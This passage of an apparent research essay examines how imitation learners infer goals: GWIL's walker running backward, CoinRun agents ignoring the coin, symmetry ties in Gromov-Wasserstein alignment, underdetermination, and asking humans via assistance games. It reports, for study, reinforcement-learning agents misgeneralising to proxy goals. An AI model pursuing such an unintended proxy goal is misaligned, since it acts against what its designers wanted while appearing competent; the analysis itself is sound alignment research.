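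*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that produced this situation in CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got through the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it was trained on.

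These agents learned from rewards rather than demonstrations. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to the unidentifiable reward in inverse reinforcement learning, and the comparison holds when features coincide. A learner that watched an expert collect coins at the ends of levels could also conclude that the goal was either the coin or the end of the level, and it would have less evidence for choosing between them.

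Both explanations fit the training data, so something else must determine which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up whichever goal is easier to learn. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour rather than the shape. Unlike the walker, the agents in these experiments behaved consistently across random seeds. A plausible reason is that running to the end of a level is easier to learn than finding a coin, whereas a mirror image is about as easy to learn as the original.

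A learner can confuse two features even when they coincide imperfectly in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a game that gave points only for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

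Adding more levels with the coin at the end doesn't help, however varied the levels are in other ways, but adding a few with the coin elsewhere helps a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found far less misgeneralisation when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, they had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agents stopped relying on its location.

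*CoinRun* (2023) followed up these experiments. A standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent can hit a coin by accident on its way to the end, and the small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding lava and monsters. The paper also tested an agent trained with a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards there. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. An agent can learn from unrewarded levels that the coin and the end of the level are separate things, but not which of the two earned the points, so the preference for the coin presumably came from the method itself.

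### The correspondence

In the three cases so far, the expert and the learner share a set of states and actions. Skalse and colleagues build this into their framework. Even when they move a reward to a new domain, only the dynamics change, so cell 3 is still cell 3. A walker that imitates a cheetah needs one more thing, which is a map *c* from its own state-action pairs to the cheetah's. Given such a map, a reward for the expert becomes a reward for the learner:

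$$R_c(s,a) = R_E(c(s,a))$$

Suppose we know the expert's reward exactly, so shaping, features and planners add no doubt. For simplicity, let the reward equal the cheetah's forward velocity, with no cap. The walker's reward is then *u*, its own forward velocity, if *c* matches *u* with the same velocity in the cheetah, and −*u* if *c* matches it with the opposite velocity. The best policy is to run forward as fast as possible under the first reward and backward as fast as possible under the second.

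This −*u* looks like Armstrong and Mindermann's −*R*, but it has a different effect. They pair the reversed reward with a reversed planner, so the two reversals cancel and the expert's behaviour stays the same. The reversed correspondence comes with an ordinary maximiser, which does not cancel the reversal, so the learner moves in the wrong direction.

The test for a harmless ambiguity still applies if *f* returns everything there is to know about the expert, including its reward, and *g* returns the learner's optimal policy. Both correspondences give the same value of *f* but opposite policies for *g*, so the ambiguity does harm even if the learner only has to perform the task in the domain where it trained.

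More recordings of the same kind don't help here either, because each new forward run by the cheetah would also have a mirror image. If the learner's domain has an exact reflection, as the corridor does, even recordings of every task the expert can perform wouldn't break the tie, because the learner could reflect all of them at once. Only information that links the two bodies can break such a tie. In the corridor, one matched pair of cells other than the middle ones would be enough.

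The table compares what happens when a learner adopts the wrong explanation. For the correspondence, "same domain" means the learner's own.

| What is open | Wrong choice, same domain | Wrong choice, new domain | Demonstrations that help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reward, up to shaping | no change | no change, or a harmful one if the learner stored average rewards | the same reward under other dynamics or another discount factor |
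| constant reward | any behaviour possible | any behaviour possible | none, without an assumption about how the expert chooses |
| planner | reversed, if the learner maximises the inferred reward | the same | none |
| coinciding features | no change | can pursue a different goal | ones in which the features come apart |
| correspondence | can be reversed | can be reversed | none from the expert alone, if the learner's domain has an exact reflection |

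Someone who knows which way the learner should go would notice a reversed planner or a reversed correspondence as soon as they tested the learner in the training domain. No test there would reveal that a learner had confused the coin with the end of the level. The walker's error is therefore easier to catch, although it does harm sooner.

### Whether GWIL leaves a goal open

GWIL doesn't infer a reward, and its pseudo-reward would guide the learner the same way even if the cheetah had been running by mistake. Shaping and the sign flip are ambiguities about why the expert behaved as it did, so they don't arise in training.

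We can find out what GWIL is missing by supplying one piece of information at a time. The cheetah's true reward alone wouldn't tell the walker which way to run. If we instead gave the walker the right correspondence between the cheetah and itself, it could translate the recording and follow it as closely as its body allowed. It wouldn't need a reward, so GWIL is missing the correspondence. The cheetah's goal was not in doubt, since Fickinger and colleagues wrote it down before training began.

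For the walker, though, the missing translation amounts to a missing goal, because the two correspondences give different rewards in its domain. Someone who applied inverse reinforcement learning to the trained walkers without ever having seen the cheetah would infer that one was trying to go forward and the other backward. Both inferences would describe the walkers' behaviour correctly, but only one would match what the experimenters wanted.

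Avoiding rewards also has a drawback later on. Suppose someone puts a trained walker on a track with a fork. The cheetah's recording fits a reward for speed, a reward for distance and a reward for getting away from the starting point. The differences between these rewards didn't matter in training because they all favoured the same motion, but they might favour different branches at the fork. GWIL doesn't identify which reward is right, so the walker has habits from a straight track but no reward to use in working out a new plan.

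Translation and goal are also harder to separate when the correspondences differ by more than a sign. To choose between crawling and walking for the humanoid in Franzmeyer and colleagues' example, we have to decide whether the gait or the journey matters, which is already a decision about the goal. The walker's two directions don't raise this question, because both maps match velocity and differ only in which direction is positive.

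## What information breaks the tie

GWIL uses distances alone in place of the missing correspondence, which is sometimes enough. Syrota and colleagues proved that when two networks assign the same distances to the same photographs, these distances and the frequency of each region determine a unique correspondence if and only if the data have no symmetry besides the identity.

The data determine the correspondence exactly when their only symmetry is the identity. Let *A* be the true correspondence and *S* a symmetry of the data. Applying *S* and then *A* also keeps every distance and every frequency, so both maps fit the data equally well, and they differ unless *S* moves nothing. Conversely, if two correspondences both fit, applying one and then the inverse of the other maps the data onto themselves and keeps distances and frequencies, so the combined map is a symmetry. If the identity is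 the only symmetry, the two correspondences are the same.

### Exact and near symmetries

An exact symmetry requires the data to be equally frequent at every point and at its image, so even a slight excess at one point breaks the symmetry unless there is a matching excess at its image. Syrota and colleagues illustrate this with data spread evenly over a sphere, where every rotation and reflection is a symmetry. A small bump in the frequencies at one point leaves only the rotations about the axis through that point and the reflections in planes containing the axis. A second, smaller bump off the axis leaves only the reflection in the plane containing the axis and the second bump. A third bump off that plane removes this reflection too.

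The bumps can be as small as we like, so every symmetric distribution has asymmetric ones arbitrarily close to it. But a small enough disturbance can't make an asymmetric distribution symmetric. Every large rotation of an asymmetric distribution changes the frequencies somewhere by at least a fixed amount, and every small rotation changes them roughly in proportion to its angle. A small enough disturbance can't cancel these changes.

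In the corridor, an asymmetric recording does not break the tie for GWIL. The expert's positions 0, 1 and 3 lie at three different distances from each other, so the recording has no symmetry besides the identity. The mirrored learner's −3 can match only the expert's 3, and its −1 only the expert's 1, so the best matching is unique for the mirrored walk, just as it is for a faithful copy. The tie is between these two walks, not between two matchings. Unlike a network's representation of some photographs, which is given in advance, the data from GWIL's learner comes from its own behaviour. In a symmetric corridor, the learner can produce a mirror image of any recording, even an asymmetric one.

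The walker's domain has no exact front-to-back symmetry, but a near-symmetry can still lead a solver to the wrong alignment. Syrota and colleagues aligned pairs of networks trained on photographs of celebrities' faces. A face flipped left to right is still a plausible face, though the flip isn't an exact symmetry of the collection. With the plain Gromov-Wasserstein distance, the alignment failed on 10 of 35 random draws of images. On every failed draw, the map ranked the mirror image first for 87 to 99 per cent of the test faces, and the true partner first for at most 11 per cent.

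Starting the search from an easier problem reduced the failures to seven. The easier problem uses only the distribution of each point's distances to all the other points, and matches points whose distributions agree. It is convex, so a solver can find its best solution and then work gradually towards the full problem. This start does not help in the corridor, where each mirrored position has the same distances to the others as the original.

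### Nine colours and 64 times the search

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, tested whether extra computing or data can make up for a symmetry. Their problem comes from the study of perception, where researchers ask observers how different various colours look, then match one observer's colours with another's using only these differences. If this matches red with red, the two observers' colour spaces have a similar structure.

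One published set of colours has nine hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel at equal saturation and brightness. In a common geometric model of colour, adding the same amount to every hue rotates the wheel without changing any distance between colours. The ring has nine rotations, including the identity, and nine reflections, so the distances fit 18 matchings equally well.

More searching did not break the tie when Xu and Kanan increased the solver's restarts from 5 to 320. They measured displacement, which is how far the recovered matching puts colours from their true partners. On a simulated, evenly spaced ring, the displacement fell only from 0.638 to 0.623. With nine irregularly placed points and the same noise, the solver recovered the right matching at every number of restarts. In 300 repetitions on the ring, it always returned one of the 18 symmetries, with a mismatch of 0.0000,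 because all 18 solve the problem equally well.

The larger search did help when Xu and Kanan used people's judgements of the nine colours, raising exact recovery from 62 to 100 per cent. People don't perceive the colour wheel as perfectly even, so rotating their judgements produces a mismatch of 0.26, compared with at most 0.003 in the geometric model.

To judge a set of colours before anyone collects data, Xu and Kanan calculate its catastrophic cost, the smallest mismatch of any matching that moves at least half the colours by more than a quarter of the set's width. The ring's catastrophic cost stays at zero as the number of hues grows from 6 to 72. With nine colours at the same hue spacing, varying the saturation and brightness raises it to about 0.2.

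The lowest cost of any wrong matching would be a misleading guide. By that measure, a published set of 93 colours looks worse than a set of nine (0.0025 against 0.0794), because a large set contains near-duplicates that can be exchanged at almost no cost. Such exchanges also do almost no harm. The catastrophic cost of the 93-colour set is comfortably high, at 0.33.

Xu and Kanan used the catastrophic cost to choose nine better colours, relying only on geometric models of colour. They tested the choice on 93 internal representations from 12 vision networks. They split the units of each representation into two halves and matched one half's colours with the other's, so they knew the correct matching. With the same networks, solver and number of colours, the even ring led to catastrophic errors in 75.3 per cent of the representations, nine random colours in 15.1 per cent, and the chosen nine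 in 2.2 per cent. Smaller errors remained common, as exact recovery rose from 8.6 per cent with the ring to only 52.7 per cent with the chosen colours. None of the 93 representations was exactly symmetric on the ring, so near-symmetry was enough to cause catastrophic errors in most of them.

### More recordings, and different ones

More recordings of the same kind don't help in the corridor either. Suppose the expert records a second walk to the right, through positions 0, 2 and 3, and the learner must match both recordings together. A learner that goes right the first time and left the second fails, because the expert's positions 1 and 2 are one unit apart while the learner's positions 1 and −2 are three units apart. But a learner that goes left both times matches every distance, so the second recording forces the two walks to go the same way without determining which way.

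A different recording can help if the expert uses something lopsided, such as the side door that cell 1 has and cell −1 lacks. Suppose the door leads to a room one unit away, in both the expert's corridor and the learner's. The expert walks from cell 0 to cell 1 and through the door, so its three positions form a right angle. A learner starting in cell 0 can produce that shape only by using the same door, which rules out the mirrored solution. This corresponds to choosing other colours, and it requires someone who knows where the learner's domain is lopsided. Fickinger and colleagues gave the walker only a run, but the demonstration might also include movements that knees can perform in only one direction.

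Some researchers have tried to choose between correspondences by adding a general preference instead of collecting new data. In *AlignFlow*, Grover, Chute and colleagues (2020) required that translating a data point into the other domain and back return exactly the original. They acknowledge that this reduces the ambiguity but doesn't provably eliminate it. The corridor's reflection meets the requirement, since it takes cell 3 to cell −3 and then back to cell 3.

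Galanti, Benaim and Wolf (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs*, prefer the simplest map that fits. They argue that simplicity explains why networks can translate between kinds of images without matched examples, and their experiments with images support this. But changing a sign is hardly more complex than keeping it, so simplicity gives at most a weak reason to prefer the right map in the corridor.

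### Tasks that both bodies perform

The proxy tasks of Kim and colleagues rule out correspondences one task at a time. Let $\Gamma_i$ be the set of maps that keep the dynamics of optimal behaviour in task *i* and never translate a suboptimal action into an optimal one. With *N* shared tasks, the learner looks for a map in

$$\Gamma_1 \cap \Gamma_2 \cap \dots \cap \Gamma_N$$

and hopes that it also works for the new task. Kim and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by its alignment complexity, the number of shared tasks that the learner needs before it can perform the new one without practice.

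In the corridor, the choice of tasks matters more than their number. If the shared task is to reach either end, with equal rewards, the identity and the reflection are both valid maps. Both are also valid for the task of returning to the centre, so a hundred tasks like these would leave both maps in the intersection. A single task with its only goal at the left end removes the reflection, and the learner can then translate the expert's walk to the right correctly. Kim and colleagues leave finding the smallest sufficient set of tasks to future work.

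In one experiment, a two-jointed robot arm had to trace letters by following an expert whose view of the scene was rotated by 180 degrees. The tasks that the arm and the expert shared were reaching for various points. The expert's demonstrations, once translated, were about as useful as demonstrations by the learner's own arm. Third-person imitation learning, an earlier method that uses no shared tasks, succeeded at reaching when the view was rotated by 30 degrees but failed at the letters. The larger angle may not be the only reason, since tracing letters is also a different task from reaching.

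The learner's body still has to demonstrate every shared task. For a walker, though, a slow step forward might be enough to determine the direction, and a slow step is easier to program than a run.

### A single matched pair

A known pair of matching points is an even smaller requirement. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) prove in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that one pair can determine a whole map between two domains. They study methods that translate between kinds of data, such as upright and rotated digits, by matching the overall distribution of the translated data to that of the target data. If the digits followed a bell curve with mean μ, the map *x* → 2μ − *x* would preserve that distribution, so the method might translate a 4 into a rotated 3.

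Their theorem makes several assumptions:

- The true map is smooth and invertible.
- Each input number affects few enough output numbers that, for every input, some group of outputs has only that input as a common influence.
- These influences vary enough across the data to reveal their pattern.
- The known pair is a random draw from the data.

From the invertible maps that fit the distributions and the pair, the learner then chooses one with the fewest such influences. This requirement excludes maps that mix the numbers together, as most rotations do. The remaining maps can only reorder the numbers or transform each one separately, and only a finite number of these match the distributions. The known pair rules out all but the true map. Any transformation of a single number that keeps its distribution, other than the identity, leaves at most one value unchanged, as the bell curve's reflection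 does with μ. A random pair therefore rules it out with probability one. In practice, Shrestha and colleagues find that up to ten pairs are usually enough for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

In the corridor, any matched pair settles the direction except the pair of middle cells. The assumption about the random draw is important here because both walkers start in the middle, so someone with only one known pair would probably have that one. A similar problem arises with the cheetah and the walker. Matching a motionless cheetah with a motionless walker can't rule out a gait with reversed velocities, because reversing a velocity of zero changes nothing.

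Without the assumption about influences, a learner may need more pairs. Syrota and colleagues show that determining an isometry takes one more pair than there are dimensions, if the points are in general position, so a space with the cheetah's 23 dimensions would take 24 pairs. But a body's physics already excludes most isometries, so the walker might need far fewer.

### Comparing some numbers directly

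Another option is to keep the Gromov-Wasserstein distance and add a term that isn't blind to reflections. Demetci, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting invariances and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances*, minimise a weighted sum:

$$\alpha \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \left| d_X(x_i, x_{i'}) - d_Y(y_j, y_{j'}) \right|^2 u_{ij}\, u_{i'j'} + (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j,k,l} (x_{ik} - y_{jl})^2\, u_{ij}\, v_{kl}$$

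The first part is the usual mismatch of distances. The second compares the raw numbers that describe each point, where $x_{ik}$ is the *k*-th number of expert point *i*. The new coupling *v* specifies which of the expert's numbers correspond to which of the learner's, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two parts. Anyone who knows that one of the expert's numbers means the same thing as one of the learner's can build this into *v*, which is why the title of the published version, *Breaking isometric ties and introducing priors in Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (2024), mentions priors.

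When Demetci and colleagues matched handwritten digits from two collections, the ordinary distance confused sixes with twos, probably because one looks roughly like a mirror image of the other. Adding the extra term reduced these errors. They also matched brain cells from mice with brain cells from bearded lizards, using genes both species inherited from a common ancestor. Without being told which genes corresponded, the method matched four of six cell types correctly. It matched five when given 20 per cent of the gene pairs, and all six when given 60 per cent.

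In the corridor, the result depends heavily on which number we compare. The table gives the lowest squared mismatch from the expert's walk of 0, 1, 3, first for several uses of distances and then for the second term alone. The mirrored and reversed walks both have a return of −3, while the shifted walk has the same return as the expert's, 3. A useful measure would therefore penalise the mirrored and reversed walks but not the shifted one.

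| What we compare | Mirrored: 0, −1, −3 | Reversed: 3, 1, 0 | Shifted: 5, 6, 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| distances between positions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| distances, with the time step as an extra coordinate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| distances, matched strictly in time order | 0 | 4/9 | 0 |
| positions | 22/3 | 0 | 25 |
| steps, with their direction | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| sizes of steps, without direction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

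Comparing positions penalises the mirrored walk, but it penalises the harmless shift more and doesn't penalise the reversed walk at all. Demetci and colleagues prove that a shift doesn't affect which matching is best under their measure. That is enough for finding a matching, but GWIL uses the mismatch value as a reward, and a shift changes that value.

Comparing steps gives the right answer for all three walks because both recordings use positive numbers for steps to the right. If the learner's recording used positive numbers for steps to the left, the same term would favour the mirrored walk, so the shared sign convention is what breaks the tie. For the walker, comparing its forward velocity directly with the cheetah's would be enough.

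The last row illustrates Xu and Kanan's warning that a prior with the same symmetry as the data can't break the tie. Neither a prior that turns with the wheel on the colour ring nor a prior on speed without direction in the corridor helps break it.

The weight α is also hard to choose. In tests on pairs of image collections, the best value ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and Demetci and colleagues selected it by accuracy on known answers, which a learner without a reward doesn't have. Any α below 1 will break an exact tie between the two directions, but in a near-tie the second term must be strong enough to overcome any advantage the wrong direction has.

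### Time order

Fickinger and colleagues suggest adding the time step to the state to distinguish repeated state-action pairs. This doesn't restore the order of events, as the second row of the table shows. With time as the first coordinate, the expert's moments are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3), and the distances between them are √2, √5 and √13. The reversed walk has the moments (0, 3), (1, 1) and (2, 0), with the same three distances. Reflecting the time axis, like reflecting any other axis, leaves the Gromov-Wasserstein distance unchanged.

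Order affects the mismatch only if we require earlier moments to match earlier moments. The reversed walk then has a squared mismatch of 4/9. The mirrored walk still has none, because it visits the mirrored positions in the right order. Time order therefore distinguishes a walk from its reversal, but not from its pure mirror image.

The order of moments in the demonstration could still help the walker, whose backward run may be closer to a film played in reverse than to a mirror image. It would help more if the gait is uneven. If the distance between two moments depended only on the time between them, as it does for a point moving steadily around a circle, the pattern of distances would be the same in both directions. A run with a quick push-off and a slow recovery is easier to distinguish from its reverse. Using the order requires no new recording, but strict matching also penalises a learner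 that performs the right motion at a different pace. Time-warping methods can allow for this because they stretch the timing without reversing it.

### A small reward for the task

A reward for the task can break the tie between the two directions even if it gives very little information about how to move. In the corridor of seven cells, both walks earn the maximum pseudo-reward of zero. Adding a reward of 1, or even 0.01, for reaching cell 3 makes the walk to the right strictly better. But a reward for reaching either end, or for speed in any direction, would not break the tie.

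A learner may still miss the reward if it is added late in training. A learner that has settled on walking left, but steps right one time in ten in every cell, reaches the right-hand end in about one episode in 730, so it rarely finds the reward there. An untrained learner that steps at random reaches that end in half of its episodes, so it is better to supply the reward from the start.

Fickinger and colleagues combined GWIL with a sparse reward in the maze and on the cartpole, where the learner earned the reward only by keeping the pole up for ten consecutive steps. Neither test shows whether such a reward can correct a wrong direction, because the learner could not have chosen a wrong direction in either task. They did not try the combination on the walker, which would have been the natural test.

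### A few recordings by the learner's body

The most direct remedy is to show the learner its own body doing the task. In *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning*, Chu, Ma and colleagues (2026) combine many recordings of a foreign expert with as little as one labelled expert run in the learner's domain and a larger set of unlabelled runs, most of them random. Their method, AdaptDICE, trains a classifier to recognise the labelled run among the others and turns its output into a pseudo-reward. It then learns a translation under which the foreign expert's value estimates agree with this pseudo-reward, so the labelled run influences which correspondence the method learns.

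In the corridor, one labelled walk to the right settles the direction. Unlabelled random walks don't, because swapping left and right leaves both the corridor and the distribution of walks unchanged. But a learner with the labelled walk could copy it and would no longer need the expert.

Chu and colleagues tested six tasks with simulated bodies and robot arms. On HalfCheetah, where the learner had a modified version of the expert's body, AdaptDICE averaged 4,171 over five seeds (standard deviation 2,659), while GWIL scored −801. The researchers suggest that GWIL failed because it can learn only up to an isometry, but they didn't test this explanation. They also trained GWIL on existing recordings, whereas the original method scores new episodes from the current policy. That change could account for much of the failure.

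On two of the six tasks, AdaptDICE did slightly better without the foreign expert's contribution to the policy than with it, scoring 2,534 against 2,290 on Hopper and 3,922 against 3,673 on Ant. The recordings from the learner's side were enough on those tasks. On HalfCheetah, the learner needed both sources, because this version scored −2 and so did one that relied only on the foreign expert's weights. The full method's score on HalfCheetah rose to 9,296 with five labelled runs instead of one, and to 10,106 with one labelled run and five times as many unlabelled ones, five of them by an expert.

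## What the case shows about inferring goals

The walker's two directions support a short argument about what a learner can get from a demonstration:

1. GWIL uses only the distances between the cheetah's state-action pairs.
2. A forward run and a backward run by the walker match those distances equally well.
3. Evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well gives no reason to prefer either of them.
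4. So if the walker runs forward, something other than those distances selected that direction.

The claim about distances is easy to check, because the cheetah's recording enters the pseudo-reward in no other way. (The number of recorded steps sets the weights, but it is the same whichever way the walker runs.)

The tie between the two runs is exact for the mirrored walk in the corridor but less certain for the walker. Fickinger and colleagues didn't measure it there, and a backward run doesn't prove it. The physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. A prediction follows only from several hypotheses together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is false but not which one. If someone expects a walker to run forward and it runs backward, the cause could be tied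 distances, a poor coupling or training that got stuck.

The argument still holds in a weaker form if the two runs only nearly tie. The distances would then slightly favour whichever direction lets the walker's knees and feet better reproduce the cheetah's pattern. That could be backward, whatever the experimenters wanted.

The step from equal fit to no preference is an application of Bayes' rule. Let *F* be the hypothesis that the walker should run forward, *B* the hypothesis that it should run backward, and *D* the distances:

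$$\frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(B)}$$

If *D* is equally probable under both hypotheses, the middle ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that watches a person start to build one of two shapes out of blocks. The first block is the same for both shapes, so the robot's belief about which shape the person wants doesn't change.

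The walker still has to move in one direction or the other. In the 2022 experiment, the random seed determined which, and a walker with a different body might move in whichever direction is easier. Neither the seed nor the ease of movement provides any information about the task.

### The direction in the recording

The cheetah's recording shows which way it ran, because it includes a forward velocity with a plus sign. GWIL discards that sign, so the fault lies with the method rather than the demonstration. The argument therefore applies only to the evidence a learner uses, which may be less than the recording contains.

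But the plus sign is defined in the cheetah's coordinates, and the walker can't use it without knowing which of its own directions corresponds to the cheetah's positive direction. A programmer who knows that forward is positive in both simulators could supply this in a line of code, but the information would then come from the programmer.

Recording both bodies in a shared frame, for example with one camera, would remove the reflection, but it settles what the task is only if the task depends on a direction in that frame. The task on a one-way track does, because both bodies should go east. In an example from Franzmeyer and colleagues, a robot arm learns to put an apple on a plate by watching a person do it. If the person's plate was east of the apple and the robot's plate is to the west, a robot that copies the direction of the movement will carry the apple away from the plate. It should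 copy the movement relative to the plate. Even with a shared frame, then, the learner must still choose among directions in the world, relative to its body and relative to an object. These agree if the learner starts in the same place as the expert, faces the same way and has the same things around it.

### Choosing among seeds

Fickinger and colleagues address this in practice by trying several seeds. If both directions earn the same pseudo-reward, a person who knows that forward is right has to pick the better walker.

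The person only has to choose between two videos, which most people would find far easier than writing a reward function. This is a sensible approach for one ambiguity with two outcomes, but the number of training runs needed grows quickly as ambiguities are added. If a task has ten independent ambiguities of this kind, and training resolves each at random with even odds, it would take an average of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, runs to get one policy with all ten right. A person could settle all ten by answering ten questions.

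Rerunning also fails if no run produces the right direction. When Kim, Lee and colleagues used GWIL to have five cheetahs imitate a walker, all five crept backward, so there was no forward-moving one to choose.

Franzmeyer and colleagues relied on the same kind of knowledge to score their learners, since they had to know the target direction. They used distance in that direction because it was the only part of the reward common to all three bodies.

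### Whether one copy is right

Franzmeyer and colleagues call cross-domain imitation under-defined because the problem has no unique optimal policy for the learner. On this view, it may be a mistake to call the backward walker wrong, since the problem doesn't specify that the learner should walk forward.

That is true of the problem as the learner receives it, which consists of a recording and a body. But Fickinger and colleagues call the backward run suboptimal, so they had a standard for the walker that the learner lacked. Their humanoid could imitate a cheetah by crawling or by walking, and there may be no standard for that case until somebody chooses one. Franzmeyer and colleagues' method lets the user make this kind of choice by setting how many features of the expert's state to keep. They suggest keeping few if the learner should be free to find its own way of moving, and perhaps outdo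 the expert, and keeping more if it should copy the expert closely. Both aims are reasonable, and the recording can't show which one the user has.

In other tasks, any shifted or rotated copy is correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac deliberately treat shifted and rotated structures as the same in their block-building task, because the person doesn't care where the structure stands or which way it faces. GWIL also ignores shifts and rotations, but it does so in every task, including those where position or direction matters to the person.

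If a person already knows the answer, the learner can get it by asking. If nobody has decided, asking will prompt a decision, which may depend on how the learner words the question.

### Transient and permanent underdetermination

Philosophers of science call underdetermination transient if it holds only for the evidence we have now, and permanent if it holds for all possible evidence. The underdetermination in the walker's case would be permanent if its domain had an exact reflection and the expert's recordings were the only evidence. It is transient if evidence can include anything that links the two bodies, and a single velocity with a known sign would then end it.

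The best-known example of the permanent kind also involves a symmetry. Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Bas van Fraassen used this to argue that even our best theories can have rivals that no evidence could rule out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford replies that these rivals only add a claim about the universe's velocity, which physicists can leave out while keeping Newton's laws.

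This reply isn't available to the walker, which can suspend judgement about the direction only by standing still. Standing still is also a choice, and it brings the walker no closer to any goal.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin give two other reasons not to worry much about such rivals. One is that scientists keep developing new instruments and background knowledge, so two theories that make the same predictions today may not do so later. Similarly, a walker that can't tell the directions apart today could do so after someone adds a sensor or a matched pair of states. The other is that evidence can support one of two theories with the same consequences more strongly, because that theory may follow from a more general one that has support of its own. A learner that had watched many bodies run, most of them towards their own front, would have a good reason to expect the same here. That reason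 is compatible with the argument because it doesn't come from the cheetah's distances, but a learner that relied on it would be wrong if its task was to back up.

Stanford argues that even transient underdetermination undermines our warrant for current theories as long as the predicament "recurs for each theory and body of evidence we consider". In imitation, it recurs for each learner with a different body. Once someone has specified that the cheetah's velocity corresponds to the walker's, the walker can run forward, but this correspondence doesn't help a robot arm that watches the same cheetah.

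### Keeping both hypotheses and asking

Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind GWIL, had earlier worked on a different approach, in which a learner stays uncertain about the goal and acts on that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. A hidden parameter θ fixes the reward. Only the human observes θ, but both players know how probable each value was at the outset, and both receive the same reward:

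$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here *s* is the state, and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions. Because the robot's payoff is the human's reward, the robot gains by learning θ, and designers don't have to add learning as a separate goal. The game also keeps the robot from adopting the human's desires as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee without coming to want it itself.

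Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ. Once it can learn nothing more, it should maximise the average of the possible rewards, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

For the walker, let θ be the direction the experimenters want. Running in that direction earns a reward of 1, running the other way earns −1, and standing still earns 0. If both directions are equally likely to be right, running either way earns ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 on average, the same as standing still. If asking reduces the reward by *c* and always gets a true answer, the walker can ask, run the right way and earn 1 − *c*. It should therefore ask whenever *c* is less than 1.

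A learner that already leans one way has less to gain. If it gives its favoured direction a probability *p* of being right, a guess is worth 2*p* − 1, and asking is better only if

$$c < 2(1 - p)$$

| Probability of the favoured direction | Value of guessing | Ask if the cost is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

These results depend heavily on the stakes. If running the wrong way is worth −100, perhaps because there is a staircase behind the walker, a guess at even odds has an expected value of −49.5. Even at 99 per cent confidence, the expected value is −0.01, so a walker that can't ask should stand still.

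*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into assistants based on language models. Its method, REVOIR, asks a question only if it estimates that asking is worth more, after costs, than acting. Many other methods ask whichever question reduces uncertainty most, even though the answer can be irrelevant to the outcome. A walker using such a method might ask how fast the cheetah was trying to go before asking which way. In a test on household planning with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and needed only about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions as they reasoned more.

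Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also allow the user to correct the assistant after it acts, which can make a question unnecessary. Suppose a wrong start costs the walker's owner *w* in total, including the trouble of correcting it. If the walker guesses at even odds and accepts the correction, the result is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w) = 1 - \tfrac{w}{2}$$

This is better than checking whether *w* is less than 2*c*. Rerunning GWIL until someone approves of the result is much the same strategy. It suits a simulator, where a wrong start takes only some computing time and a glance at a video, but not a real walker that could fall down a staircase behind it.

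GWIL's learner couldn't ask a person about the goal, because it has a policy but no list of hypotheses. Someone would have to build that list, perhaps by grouping the results of many seeds, and turn it into a question a person can answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a similar method for robot arms. In its example, a person shows a robot how to carry coffee but takes little care over how far the coffee stays from people. The robot detects which features of the task the person taught poorly, shows two movements that differ in those features, tells the person what it is unsure about and asks which movement they prefer. In simulation, asking about the neglected features improved on a standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions.

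Two videos of the walker, one for each direction, would make an ideal question of this kind. But Merker and colleagues use variation in the teaching data to look for neglected features, and the cheetah's direction never varied, so their test would probably count direction as well taught. They also assume a supplied set of candidate features. If that set included speed but not direction, the learner could not tell the two videos apart and would learn nothing from the person's choice.

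### Demonstrations meant to teach

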